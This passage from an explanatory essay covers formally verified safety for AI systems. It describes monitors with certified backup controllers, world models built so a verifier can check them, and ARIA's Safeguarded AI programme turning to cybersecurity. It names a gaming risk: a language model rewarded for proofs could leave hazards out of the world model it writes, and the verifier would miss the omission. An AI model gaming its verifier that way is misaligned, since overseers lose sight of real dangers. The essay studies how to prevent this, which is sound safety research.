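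The results from neural control apply more directly to this design than to any other in the family, because the backup can be a small controller for a physical system with known equations, which researchers can already certify. The size of the backup's certified region also determines how much freedom the advanced network has. If the engineer could certify the backup only between −0.5 and 0.5, the monitor would have to reject the harmless move from 0.4 to 0.9. Shi and colleagues' certified training enlarged a quadrotor's certified region 16-fold, so the resulting controller, used as a backup, could give a more capable network much more freedom.

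A moving car's backup can't be an off switch, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving it a more limited specification and a world model with fewer assumptions. For example, the main controller might be designed to reach the destination, assuming that the lane markings are visible, while the backup is designed to stop the car, assuming only that the brakes and the sensors for nearby obstacles work. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

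The design depends on mistakes being reversible. A drone that has drifted can fly back, but an assistant can't undo the leak of a confidential file once a stranger has read it. For irreversible actions, the monitor has to check the action itself, so the engineer again needs an exact specification of what the assistant may send.

### Learning a world model that a verifier can use

The chess example also suggests working on the world model. If a domain's rules are simpler than a good policy for acting in it, people may be able to understand the world model even when they can't understand the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether the world model or the policy is easier to make interpretable in a given domain.

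In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents learn world models designed for formal analysis. Delgrange calls training a policy first and verifying it later "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" in changing surroundings. An agent would instead learn its policy and a simplified model of its surroundings together. Throughout training, a verifier would check the policy against the model, while the agent estimated how far to trust the model.

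Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that delivers packages and must never hit anyone. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relied on this prediction would approve the route. Delgrange wants the model to include a measure of its own reliability, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data.

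One way to do this is to keep every world model that fits the data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. Suppose the data show only that the multiplier in the control example lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Changing the controller from u = −1.5x to u = −2x makes the state shrink faster for every multiplier in that range, so the agent accepts the change. A further change to u = −1.9x would be better if the multiplier is 1.9 but worse if it is 2.2, so the agent must reject it until the data show that the multiplier is below 1.95. According to Delgrange, existing methods of this kind need a great deal of data and don't scale to general settings.

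For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange proposes that a language model write the world model as a program in a formal modelling language. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model revises the program and the task specification. A verifier then looks for inconsistencies and counterexamples, and the robot tries the resulting policy and collects new observations. The verifier's results could also serve as rewards for training the language model.

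Rewarding successful proofs gives the language model an incentive to leave forklifts out of the world model, because a world model without them is easier to verify. The verifier can't detect the omission, because its proof is correct for the program it received. To discourage this, training would also have to reward the program for predicting observations that the language model hasn't seen, and even that would miss dangers too rare to appear in the data. Delgrange acknowledges that errors in the model or specification could grow as the process repeats. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, so it offers no evidence yet that the benefits outweigh this risk.

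### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that gatekeepers work in practice. In its first thesis, ARIA suggested early demonstrations in areas such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. It also intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning track shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview announcing the decision that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund would probably soon be developed without its help. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. ARIA moved the £18 million to its proof tools, which it had designed for controllers of physical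 systems and now extended to software and hardware verification, among other things.

ARIA then changed the planned applications. It announced on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that existing projects on physical systems could finish, but that it wouldn't hold the planned second funding round for them and would concentrate new work on cybersecurity. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not release the most dangerous models openly, in which case a gatekeeper could be a safer way to give people access to them. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper cannot stop someone who can use the same model without one, so it makes sense to strengthen the systems that such a person might attack.

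Dalrymple's preferred first test was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, that now communicates over the internet. An earlier programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, is a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. By December 2026, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break the results. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call.

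ARIA stopped the track before choosing anyone to carry out the main work, so the cancellation isn't evidence that training for proof had failed. Dalrymple's reason also applies to some parts of the track more than others. According to a summary on the grants website fundsforNGOs, the track also included training policies with safety guarantees over a limited period, along with backup policies. Better general models can write more proofs and help engineers run this kind of training, but how easily a controller can be proved safe still depends partly on how it was trained. The programme gave up an opportunity to test designing for verifiability on larger systems, and it has no result for or against the idea. ARIA still funds smaller projects on certificates and verified machine learning.

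The decision favours relying on general models to find proofs over building specialised AI to do it, but it is weaker evidence about where proofs can work. ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as reasons for choosing cybersecurity, but software also avoids many of the difficulties that proofs face elsewhere. Its specifications can be exact, and its world model may need to describe little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A verified firewall would therefore be little evidence about whether anyone could prove that a medical assistant is safe.

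The cybersecurity work nevertheless follows Dijkstra's principle quite closely. AI agents can write a program and its proof together and change the program when the proof fails. The software is designed to be verifiable, but the model that writes it can be as opaque as any other.
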